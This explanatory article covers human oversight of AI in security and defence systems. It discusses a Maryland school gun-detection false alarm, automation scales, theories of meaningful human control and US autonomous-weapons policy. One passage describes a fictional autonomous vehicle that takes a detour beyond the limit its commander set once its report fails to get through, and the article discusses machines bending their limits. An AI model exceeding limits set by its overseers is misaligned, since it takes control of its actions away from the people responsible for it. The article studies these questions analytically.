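# Human oversight and automation in AI-based security and defence systems

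## Decisions, loops and degrees of automation

Human oversight of AI in security and defence means the ways people approve, supervise or stop the actions of machine-learning systems. Armed forces use such systems to find and rank targets, police to match faces against watchlists, border agencies to screen travellers, and network defenders to spot and block intrusions. Nearly every organisation that runs one says that a human stays in control, which can describe an analyst who studies each case at length or an operator who has a few seconds to cancel an action. Engineers, lawyers and soldiers have developed terms to distinguish these arrangements.

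A small case at a Maryland school includes most of what the vocabulary has to describe. On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was waiting outside Kenwood High School after football practice with a bag of crisps. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), Omnilert, a program that searches security camera footage for guns, issued an alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a member of the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, which draws on the lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed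 and searched the student and three friends but found no gun.

Under the district's procedure, reviewers in its safety office were responsible for deciding whether to send armed police, and they correctly cancelled the alert. Principals receive alerts for awareness only. But fifteen people received this one, ten of them in the police department, according to a state inspector general's report covered by The Baltimore Banner, and anyone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed the message only after the police had cleared the grounds. The students' lawyer gives a harsher account in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, saying that the principal overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on the point. The complaint also says that the company's own monitoring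 staff looked at the image and approved it before it went to the school. So people were involved at every stage between the software and the police, and one of them, probably unknowingly, undid the correct decision of three others.

### The decision loop and the classifier inside it

Analysts call this kind of process a decision loop, a repeated sequence of sensing, identifying, deciding, acting and assessing the result. At Kenwood, the cameras did the sensing, the software did the identifying, and the safety office was supposed to decide. Acting meant notifying the police, who drove to the school, and assessment came when the officers searched the students and reported what they had found. A military strike follows the same sequence, from a drone's camera to a damage assessment. Soldiers call the part from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain.

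Systems usually use machine learning for the identifying step, in the form of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. To build one that detects guns, developers collect a large set of images, people label each one as showing a gun or not, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels as often as possible. Nobody writes an explicit rule for what a gun looks like. The classifier works best on scenes that resemble its training data. Dusk, glare or an odd camera angle can make it less accurate in ways that are hard to predict and to explain afterwards. In the Kenwood case, the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, while a company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag had caused it.

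The classifier produces a score for each new image. The complaint puts the Kenwood score at 90%. That score means a nine-in-ten chance of a gun only if someone has checked a large number of past cases and found that about nine in ten alerts with that score were real, a property engineers call calibration. Fewer than 1% of the county's thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, so either scores of 90% were very rare or they did not mean a nine-in-ten chance of a gun. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this finding as 99% false positives, which is a slightly stronger claim, because an alert on a police officer's holstered pistol would be a correct detection and still need no response.

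The system raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold produces more false alarms (alerts on harmless objects) but fewer misses (guns that trigger no alert). The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose the score is the true probability *p* that the object is a gun, and let *F* be the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. Raising the alert is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold should be 1%, and alerts just above it will be false about 99 times in 100.

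Omnilert describes a similar choice in its statement to WMAR-2 News. The company says it built the system to send anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. On that reasoning, many false alarms are expected even when the system works properly, and the reviewers are essential. The reasoning also depends on false alarms doing little harm, which is true only if nobody acts on an alert after it has been cancelled.

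Because guns are rare, almost none of the alerts that reviewers see are threats, even if each camera seldom raises a false alarm. The students' lawyer puts the county's false alarms at 12 a day, which is roughly one every two years for each of the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted.

Reviewers cannot act on a threat that the system fails to flag. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate while an Omnilert system was running, but the system issued no alert. *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (Undark, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the gun never came into view of a camera with gun detection switched on. The company has since advised schools to enable detection on every eligible camera. People also choose which cameras run detection, and here that choice mattered more than anything a reviewer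 could have done on the day.

### In, on and out of the loop

Official language mostly uses three labels for the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, no person can intervene in time once the system is activated.

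*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should stop using the labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects first that the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver who steers and sets adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping speed and distance. The US Air Force faces the same difficulty with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside a crewed fighter. The fighter's pilot would be "calling plays", in the words of a former Air Force secretary. Some would place that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

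A more damaging objection is that the labels set no minimum for what the person contributes. Someone who approves a strike is "in the loop" whether they studied it for twenty minutes or two seconds. The labels also leave out everyone whose earlier choices shaped the decision, such as the people who chose the training data, the threshold or the list of phones that would receive alerts. DiNapoli would replace the labels with meaningful human control, a disputed standard that requires control in substance as well as in form.

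The labels can still be useful. A 2024 White House framework forbids US agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. That decision is clearly defined and belongs to the president, so the prohibition is specific. DiNapoli accepts that loops may suit isolated, well-defined decisions of this kind. The labels are too coarse for most targeting and policing systems, which consist of many linked decisions.

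### Degrees of automation

Engineers had a more detailed scale decades earlier. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles, whose operators had reason to hand some of the work to a computer because the water was murky and signals were delayed. They divided the possible ways of sharing work between operator and computer into ten levels, which later authors reworded slightly.

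| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
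| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts without any regard to the person |

"Human in the loop" covers every level up to 5, from systems that list options to systems that ask a person to approve a single one. Level 6 is the clearest case of a human on the loop. At level 7, the person could be on or out of the loop, depending on whether they can still halt an action after learning of it. From level 8 upwards, the person is out of the loop for practical purposes.

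A single number still can't fully describe a system's automation, because a designer can automate the search for information almost completely and leave the final action to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions, each with its own degree of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These correspond to the first four steps of the decision loop. The fifth step, assessment, consists of acquiring and analysing information about the result.

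In a hypothetical system, software steers the cameras of several drones over a section of the front, detects vehicles, ranks them by military value and shows an operator the top-ranked one with a proposed strike. Two versions of the system are identical except that the first fires only if the operator approves the strike, while the second fires after two minutes unless the operator vetoes it.

| Function | What the system does | Approval version | Veto version |
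|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Steers the cameras and displays where they have looked | 7 | 7 |
| Analysing it | Classifies and ranks the vehicles and displays the ranking | 7 | 7 |
| Selecting a decision | Recommends one strike | 4 | 4 |
| Carrying it out | Fires on approval, or fires unless vetoed | 5 | 6 |

The first two scores involve some judgment, since Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels for decisions and actions. An assessor could also argue that the third score rises in the veto version, because a recommendation that takes effect by default is more than a recommendation. Even so, the change on paper is only one step in one row.

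In operation, the difference between approval and veto is very large, because a strike the operator doesn't respond to is cancelled under approval but goes ahead under veto. Suppose the system proposes one strike a minute, one proposal in ten is wrong, and the operator takes two minutes to examine each proposal and never makes a mistake. In an hour the operator examines 30 of the 60 proposals, on average 27 good and 3 bad. With approval, only the 27 good strikes go ahead. With a veto, the 30 unexamined strikes also go ahead, for a total of 57, of which 3 hit wrong targets. The number of valid targets hit doubles from 27 to 54, which is a large part of the appeal to a commander. If the veto window is shortened to one minute, the operator can't finish examining any proposal, so all 60 strikes go ahead, 6 of them wrong, although the system is still at level 6.

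The scale does not measure review time, the human attention available for each recommendation. Its steps are also unequal. The step from 5 to 6 here is far larger than the step from 2 to 3 would be, so averaging the four scores would produce a meaningless number. The levels work better as a list of things to ask about than as a measurement. Sheridan later remarked with some concern that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

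The first two rows, on acquiring and analysing information, also matter, because in both versions the operator judges only what the machine has selected and will never see a vehicle that the software missed. Even a generous review period does not solve this, and it may still leave the operator open to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what it did not flag.

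### Weapons, advice and the law of war

Moving from approval to veto also changes the invented system's category in military policy. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses nearly the same definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the directive's categories to the loop labels. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, roughly corresponds to a human in the loop. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is closest to a human on the loop. The veto version belongs in the supervised category. The approval version is a semi-autonomous weapon joined to a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends an action for a person to accept or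 reject.

Inspecting a weapon's hardware does not always show which category it belongs to. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. As Just Security points out, a weapon is autonomous partly because someone has chosen to let it operate that way, and a change of orders or settings can move the same aircraft from one category to another. The definitions also fit decision-support software badly, because they apply to weapons, while the software may be used to plan an operation or propose whom to attack long before anyone aims a weapon. The White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

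The law of war applies whichever category a system falls into, and three of its duties concern targeting. *Distinction* requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precaution* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. These duties govern armed conflict, whereas police in Maryland answer to domestic law, and the Kenwood students base part of their case on the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and seizures.

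A classifier can help with distinction when the difference is visible, as between a tank and a tractor. Whether a man standing beside the tractor is a civilian may depend on what he has been doing, which a single image will seldom show. Proportionality is harder to automate, because a score for "military vehicle" doesn't estimate who else is nearby or what destroying the vehicle would achieve. The British air chief marshal Brian Burridge, whom DiNapoli quotes, thought that under the law the human at the end of the chain was expected to make a last assessment of proportionality. Precaution includes a duty to call off a mistaken strike. In the veto version, that duty rests in practice on an operator who has two minutes to consider each strike, while a new one arrives every minute.

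## What meaningful human control requires

In April 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 published a policy paper that asked the UK government to commit to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group takes its name from the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini point to an earlier use of the phrase in a 2001–02 article on robotic warfare, but they credit Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of the debate.

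The 2013 paper uses the phrase in two ways that are not quite consistent, as Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), where LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems. The 2013 paper first treats meaningful control as something a government should maintain over each attack, whatever the weapon. It later asks the government not to develop systems that could attack without such control, which makes the phrase a test of which weapons to forbid.

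The looseness of the phrase "meaningful human control" helped it spread. It was already a major theme by May 2014, when governments held their first UN talks on autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini give several reasons for this. People with no technical knowledge could understand the phrase, and it let diplomats discuss what people ought to control instead of arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins. It also had what negotiators call constructive ambiguity. Governments that wanted a ban could support it believing that no autonomous weapon would meet the standard, while governments that wanted the weapons could support it believing that their officers already exercised such control. The UN expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood (2026) thinks some states had come to find the older phrase too political, but the question of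 what the control must consist of remains the same.

### The case against letting machines decide to kill

Most people who asked for meaningful human control were worried about weapons that choose their own targets. They made three arguments, based on dignity, responsibility and unpredictability. Campaigners often treat these as one argument, although each has its own premises and weakness.

According to the dignity argument, killing someone, even a lawful enemy, is permissible only if whoever decides to do it recognises the victim as a person whose life has value. A machine cannot do this because it is not a moral agent. So when software picks the target, nobody has considered the victim's humanity in making the decision, and the killing wrongs the victim even if a soldier could lawfully have fired at the same person. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the victim loses any chance of appealing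 to the humanity of someone on the other side. The argument does not depend on the machine making mistakes, so better software would not answer it. It also does not apply to a system that only shoots down incoming rockets.

The main objection is that much killing in war already happens without anyone considering the individual victim. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. The philosopher Susanne Burri compares an autonomous weapon to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect because it is only a lion. Defenders can reply that the people who deploy the weapon do owe respect to those they kill, and that the gunner at least chose the trench. The dispute is then about whether an order such as "attack every tank in this area" is a decision about the people inside each tank. If so, the person who sends the weapon is in much the same position as the gunner. Otherwise, much accepted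 artillery fire also becomes hard to defend.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. As an argument about war, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If a weapon kills someone wrongfully, it must be possible to hold somebody responsible.
2. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough knowledge and control to foresee and prevent it.
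3. A sufficiently autonomous weapon may act in ways that neither its programmers nor its commander could foresee or prevent.
4. The machine cannot bear the responsibility, because blame and punishment mean nothing to it.
5. So some wrongful killings would leave nobody responsible, and it is wrong to use a weapon that makes this likely.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that there is no gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to a weapon's deployment. That chain shows that many people contributed, but not that any of them knew enough, which is what the second premise is about. Burri argues more convincingly that a conscientious commander deploys such a weapon only where she can tell that the conditions for permissible killing hold. If she deploys it anywhere else, she is responsible for what follows. This closes most of the moral gap,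 but part of the legal gap remains, because international criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a commander who was reasonably confident but mistaken had none of these. The same legal gap exists when a commander makes a reasonable mistake with an ordinary bomb.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) separates two kinds of responsibility that can be missing. Accountability means being a fit target for blame or praise, and answerability means being the person who has to explain what happened. An army can make an officer answerable for a weapon by giving an order, but it can't make the officer blameworthy that way.

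The argument from unpredictability is more practical. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution all require attackers to have a good idea of what their weapons will do. Machine learning systems can fail in ways that no person would expect. For example, researchers have made an image classifier label a school bus an ostrich by changing the picture in ways people barely notice. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, add that an autonomous weapon could repeat an error across many targets. If people cannot anticipate these failures, they cannot ensure that an attack is lawful.

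Wood objects that every weapon is unpredictable to some degree. Nobody knows where each fragment of a grenade will land, yet soldiers use grenades lawfully by choosing where and when to throw them. The objection has some force, and it shows that this argument, unlike the one from dignity, would weaken as testing improved. But a soldier knows roughly how far the fragments travel. A commander can keep a weapon out of situations where it is known to fail, but cannot guard in this way against a weakness nobody has discovered.

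### The moral crumple zone

A government can appear to close the responsibility gap by placing an operator beside the machine, but the operator may then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, operators had to interpret confusing automated systems during an emergency.

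A rule that demands a human in the loop can turn a responsibility gap, where nobody is to blame, into a moral crumple zone, where the blame falls on someone who had little control. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* explains why operators are so exposed to blame. Developers choose the training data and design the screen, and commanders decide where and for how long to use the weapon. Operators act last and in some ways have the least control of anyone, though public debate tends to treat them as the main safeguard. The operator in the previous section who had one minute to veto strikes that took two minutes to check would be the obvious person to blame for six wrong strikes an hour.

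### Informed decisions and three test cases

Horowitz and Scharre describe a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon every time a light bulb comes on. A human fires every shot, but nobody would call this meaningful control, and any account of meaningful control has to explain what is missing.

In 2013 Article 36 set out three requirements for meaningful human control. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a specific object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. A year later the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts critical of autonomous weapons, asked for considerably more, including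 full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of quickly aborting the attack.

Three weapons help to show what such standards would allow:

- **The mine.** An engineer buries an anti-tank mine on a road that enemy tanks use. It stays live until someone removes it.
- **The missile.** A pilot confirms that a vehicle is an enemy tank and fires a missile that homes in on it. Nobody can recall the missile.
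- **The drone.** An operator sends a drone to attack any tank it finds in a defined area over the next hour. Nobody can contact it after launch.

The Committee's standard rules out all three, including the missile, because nobody can abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre think this proves the standard wrong. Nobody could call back a stone from a sling either, and commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the catapult. They looked instead at uses of force that most people already accept, from soldiers storming a building to a pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, and found three elements in common:

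1. Operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons".
2. Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. The design and testing of the weapon, together with the training of its operators, ensure effective control over its use.

The person in the room with the light bulb lacks the first two. The pilot has all three, since a trained pilot understands what the missile will do even though nobody can recall it. The drone could also pass if its operator has good reason to think it will find only enemy tanks in the area and realistic tests support that confidence. The mine is more doubtful because the engineer's decision is well informed on the day, but knowledge of who uses the road goes out of date while the mine still works.

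Horowitz and Scharre take existing practice as their baseline. This makes their account easy for armed forces to accept, but it also means their method cannot identify accepted practices that already lack meaningful control. The second element of their account also takes its standard from the law of war. They leave open whether meaningful control is a new legal requirement or a way to ensure that people can meet the existing ones.

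### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts two conditions from the philosophy of free will to machines. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A process responds to reasons if a good enough reason to act differently could have changed the result. It may not be the person's own if someone has drugged or brainwashed them.

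Their *tracking* condition, which replaces responsiveness to reasons, requires the system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing*, which replaces ownership, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for what it does. Kozlovski illustrates tracing with the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Declaring the safety driver responsible would not satisfy the condition, because the driver would also need suitable training and a realistic chance to act on that responsibility. Tracing therefore excludes moral crumple zones, at least in principle.

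Whether the missile meets the tracking condition depends on what counts as the system. A missile in flight does not respond to moral reasons. But *Meaningful human control* (2021) applies the condition to "a human-AI system", and the pilot and missile together respond to moral reasons until launch. If the flight is short, little is likely to change before impact.

Commanders might agree a ceasefire twenty minutes into the drone's hour, or a crew might climb out of its tank to surrender. Either would be a strong reason to stop, but the drone would attack anyway. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a distinction between proximal reasons, which are narrow and close to the action, and distal reasons, which are more general and remote. After a ceasefire, the drone may follow the proximal reason perfectly by hitting every tank it finds, but fail to follow the distal one,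 which was to win a battle that is now over. The mine fails in the same way for much longer. It might still satisfy the tracing condition if a trained officer mapped the minefield and understood the consequences, so a system can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other.

Kozlovski argues that even a very capable system faces a problem because reasons do not always point to a single best action. A tank parked beside an occupied farmhouse gives a commander a reason to strike and a reason to hold fire, and two conscientious commanders might weigh them differently. A weapon meant to track the relevant reasons then has no single answer to follow. Unless someone settles such cases in advance, the software will settle them by default.

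Wood rejects tracking altogether. He argues that a thermostat is under its owner's control although it does not respond to the owner's moral reasons, such as a visitor's illness that makes a cold room dangerous. Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but uses it criminally. International law does not require weapons to respond to moral reasons, because that is the job of the people who use them.

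The gun example suggests that the two sides are partly talking about different things. Wood means control over a tool, which a person can have while using it terribly, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want control over what the tool ends up doing to people. Wood's usage is closer to ordinary speech, but it makes it much less reassuring to hear that a weapon is "under meaningful human control".

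### Different rules for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini think the search for a single formula is itself the mistake. They derive three jobs for human control from the arguments against autonomous weapons. People must act as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect life and property. How much control these jobs require depends on the weapon and its use, so they adapt a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

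- **L1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- **L3:** a program selects targets and a person must approve them.
- **L4:** a program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
- **L5:** a program selects and attacks targets on the basis of earlier instructions, with no further human involvement.

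L1 or L2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree exceptions as if-then rules based on the mission, where it happens and how the weapon works. For example, L4 might be acceptable for a system that only defends people against incoming rockets. L3 might be enough for targets that planners have already chosen, because the operator need only confirm that nothing has changed. Weapons need control closer to L1 or L2 if they have features that make them less predictable, such as learned decision-making or the ability to circle for a long time in search of targets.

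Under this scheme, the missile counts as L1 because a person picked the target, although it guides itself after launch. The mine is L5 and fails. The drone is also L5, but Amoroso and Tamburrini allow an exception when the limits on space and time are strict enough for people to reliably trace each targeting decision to a human. They would accept a salvo of missiles that divide the targets among themselves if the order is to destroy one specific line of tanks.

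In one mode, the British Brimstone missile falls on the other side of their line. It searches a "kill box" drawn by the operator and attacks what it finds there, so they argue that the missile takes the targeting decision. An earlier version that could work only in this mode did not fit the rules of engagement for the war in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that lets a person select the target with a laser. The British military thus found that drawing a box was not enough control for that war, even though Brimstone cannot circle and wait, unlike the drone, which can search its box for an hour.

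### Control set before launch

Wood argues the opposite, that people can meaningfully control a weapon even when nobody can intervene after launch. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries out its rules, and the *policy loop*, in which people set them. For Wood, meaningful control depends on people being in the policy loop.

Wood's main example resembles the drone in the test case. A soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends an autonomous weapon whose sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. To reduce the risk of mistakes, the soldier can choose an area without farms or building sites, or attack at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Engineers can limit the weapon's range and make it switch itself off after an hour. It can also be set to fire only when radar, sound and ground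 vibration all indicate a tank. If the soldier understands the weapon well enough to foresee its effects, Wood calls it a "will-extending" system, and the soldier is the author of every strike.

Suppose that vehicles the weapon could mistake for tanks enter the area at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that at least one enters during *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*rt*), and Wood's precautions reduce it by lowering *r* or *t*. If one vehicle arrives every ten hours on average, the chance is about 0.08% during a missile's 30-second flight and 9.5% during the drone's hour. For a mine, it is 91% after a day and nearly 100% after a week. Sending the drone at night might reduce the rate to one vehicle every hundred hours, lowering the chance for the hour to 1%.

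The calculation also shows that his argument depends on someone knowing *r*. That may be feasible over open country at night, but much less so in a town from which people are fleeing. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise a similar objection to a Dutch proposal to place human control at the planning stage. They argue that in a populated area, the conditions that justified launching a weapon may change quickly while it is still searching.

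Wood contrasts such weapons with "will-offloading" systems, in which a person defers to a machine's judgment. His main example is decision-support software. On Wood's view, an analyst who approves whatever the software recommends has no control despite being in the loop for every strike, while a soldier who carefully plans a mission for a drone that nobody can contact is in control despite being out of the loop. This nearly reverses the usual ranking of the loop labels. Wood accepts, however, that design and training can make people less likely to defer to decision-support software.

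### Command and mindfulness

Other writers would replace the phrase "meaningful human control" rather than define it. Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" before a deployment, setting out what an autonomous system may do in various situations. The idea is based on advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves.

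Hepworth and colleagues use the same phrase for a somewhat different idea, based on mission command, a long-established military practice in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues argue that direct control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and fails when an enemy jams the radio link, so a commander should give a machine a purpose and limits too. Part of the contrast comes from their narrow definition of control, which requires an operator with direct oversight and the ability to intervene, whereas Horowitz and Scharre would count even a missile that nobody can recall as under human control.

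In Hepworth and colleagues' main example, which is fictional, a commander orders an unmanned ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, to put concealment before speed, and to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once contact returns. They present this as a success, which it probably is for an ambulance.

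A weapon that bent its limits to serve the commander's intent would be alarming. If a drone is ordered to stop an armoured attack and the tanks drive out of the defined area, the commander's intent suggests following them, but the limits forbid it. Wood's argument needs limits that hold without exception, because they are the only human control after launch. This conflicts with the appeal of command as a model, which is that a good subordinate knows when to bend limits. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not carry over to machines, and they replace it with confidence based on testing and training.

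Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful" for much of the diplomatic deadlock. Some people take it to require a hand on the trigger. Others think an engineer who writes targeting code years earlier exercises some of the control. He also finds the word too passive, since an operator could meet the requirement by having a kill switch and never touching it. He prefers "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and reflects on their own biases and tiredness. The weapon's controls could help, for instance by making the user check other sources for signs of civilians before approving an attack.

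This describes what is missing from the room with the light bulb better than "meaningful" does, and, as he suggests, investigators could use it to judge an operator's conduct after an incident. It is less helpful in the other cases, because the engineer who lays the mine and the operator who launches the drone may both be fully mindful at the time. The existing accounts disagree about whether attention at that moment is enough, and the new word doesn't resolve that disagreement.

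### Where the accounts disagree

Few of these writers discuss exactly these three weapons, so most of the verdicts below come from applying their conditions.

| Account | Mine | Missile | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | No: the vehicle sets it off | Yes | No, if each strike is a separate attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Doubtful: the information goes out of date | Yes | Yes, with good information and testing |
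| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No: fails tracking | Yes, counting pilot and missile together | No: cannot respond to new reasons |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No: L5 | Yes: L1 | No, unless the limits are extremely tight |
| Wood | Yes, with precautions | Yes | Yes, if the operator understands its limits |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Doubtful: it cannot interpret intent | Yes | Yes, within the commander's intent |
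| Holland Michel | Doubtful: nobody is attentive when it explodes | Yes | Doubtful, for the same reason |

Wood is the most permissive about mines. He argues that requiring direct control would make weapons such as anti-tank mines inherently problematic, which he thinks they clearly are not. But control in his sense does not settle whether a weapon is acceptable. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, although a soldier who lays one chooses the place and the trigger as deliberately as a soldier who lays an anti-tank mine.

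The disagreement over the drone matters more in practice, and it depends partly on what "attack" means. Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks, and Human Rights Watch has said that control over an operation as a whole is not enough. Wood replies that in the law of war an attack can be a larger combined effort, not just a single strike. If the drone's whole hour counts as one attack, its operator started it by a positive action and knew the area and the kind of target. If each strike is an attack, the drone may carry out several that no person started, against vehicles no person has seen.

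## What governments and AI companies have promised

The Department of Defense has had a written policy on weapons that select their own targets, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012, and reissued it in January 2023 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to control every weapon by hand, though news reports have often said it does one or the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit the armed forces from developing or using autonomous weapons.

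The directive's main requirement is that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be designed to let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons and situations. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which may then operate without anyone controlling it. This is close to Wood's view that people can exercise control by setting a weapon's limits before launch.

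### Which weapons need senior approval

A weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it gets under the Pentagon's directive, which treats the three test weapons from the previous section differently. The missile is semi-autonomous, because a pilot selected its target. The mine is not covered, because the Pentagon exempts mines. The drone sent to attack any tank in an area is an autonomous weapon.

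A commander might try to avoid that last result by calling the tanks a "specific target group", which a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. The directive's glossary rules this out, because a specific target group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. Just Security complains that the Pentagon has not made clear how narrow a group must be, and the glossary mostly settles that. It doesn't settle the harder case that Just Security describes, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at one formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The drones would then have to work out which lone tanks had belonged to the formation.

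An autonomous weapon like the test drone needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They have to check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for new instructions if it can't. They also check the legal review and the testing, which must allow for an enemy who tries to fool the weapon.

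Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

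The autonomous weapons on this list may select only equipment as targets, such as an incoming missile, so a weapon designed to select people needs the review.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them, so a drone that could carry out a whole attack by itself may avoid review if the plan is for an operator to choose every target. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify the drone in any other way without specific approval. This partly addresses the concern that a change of settings could turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, but it relies on commanders following the rule, and the weapon may have no physical feature that prevents the change.

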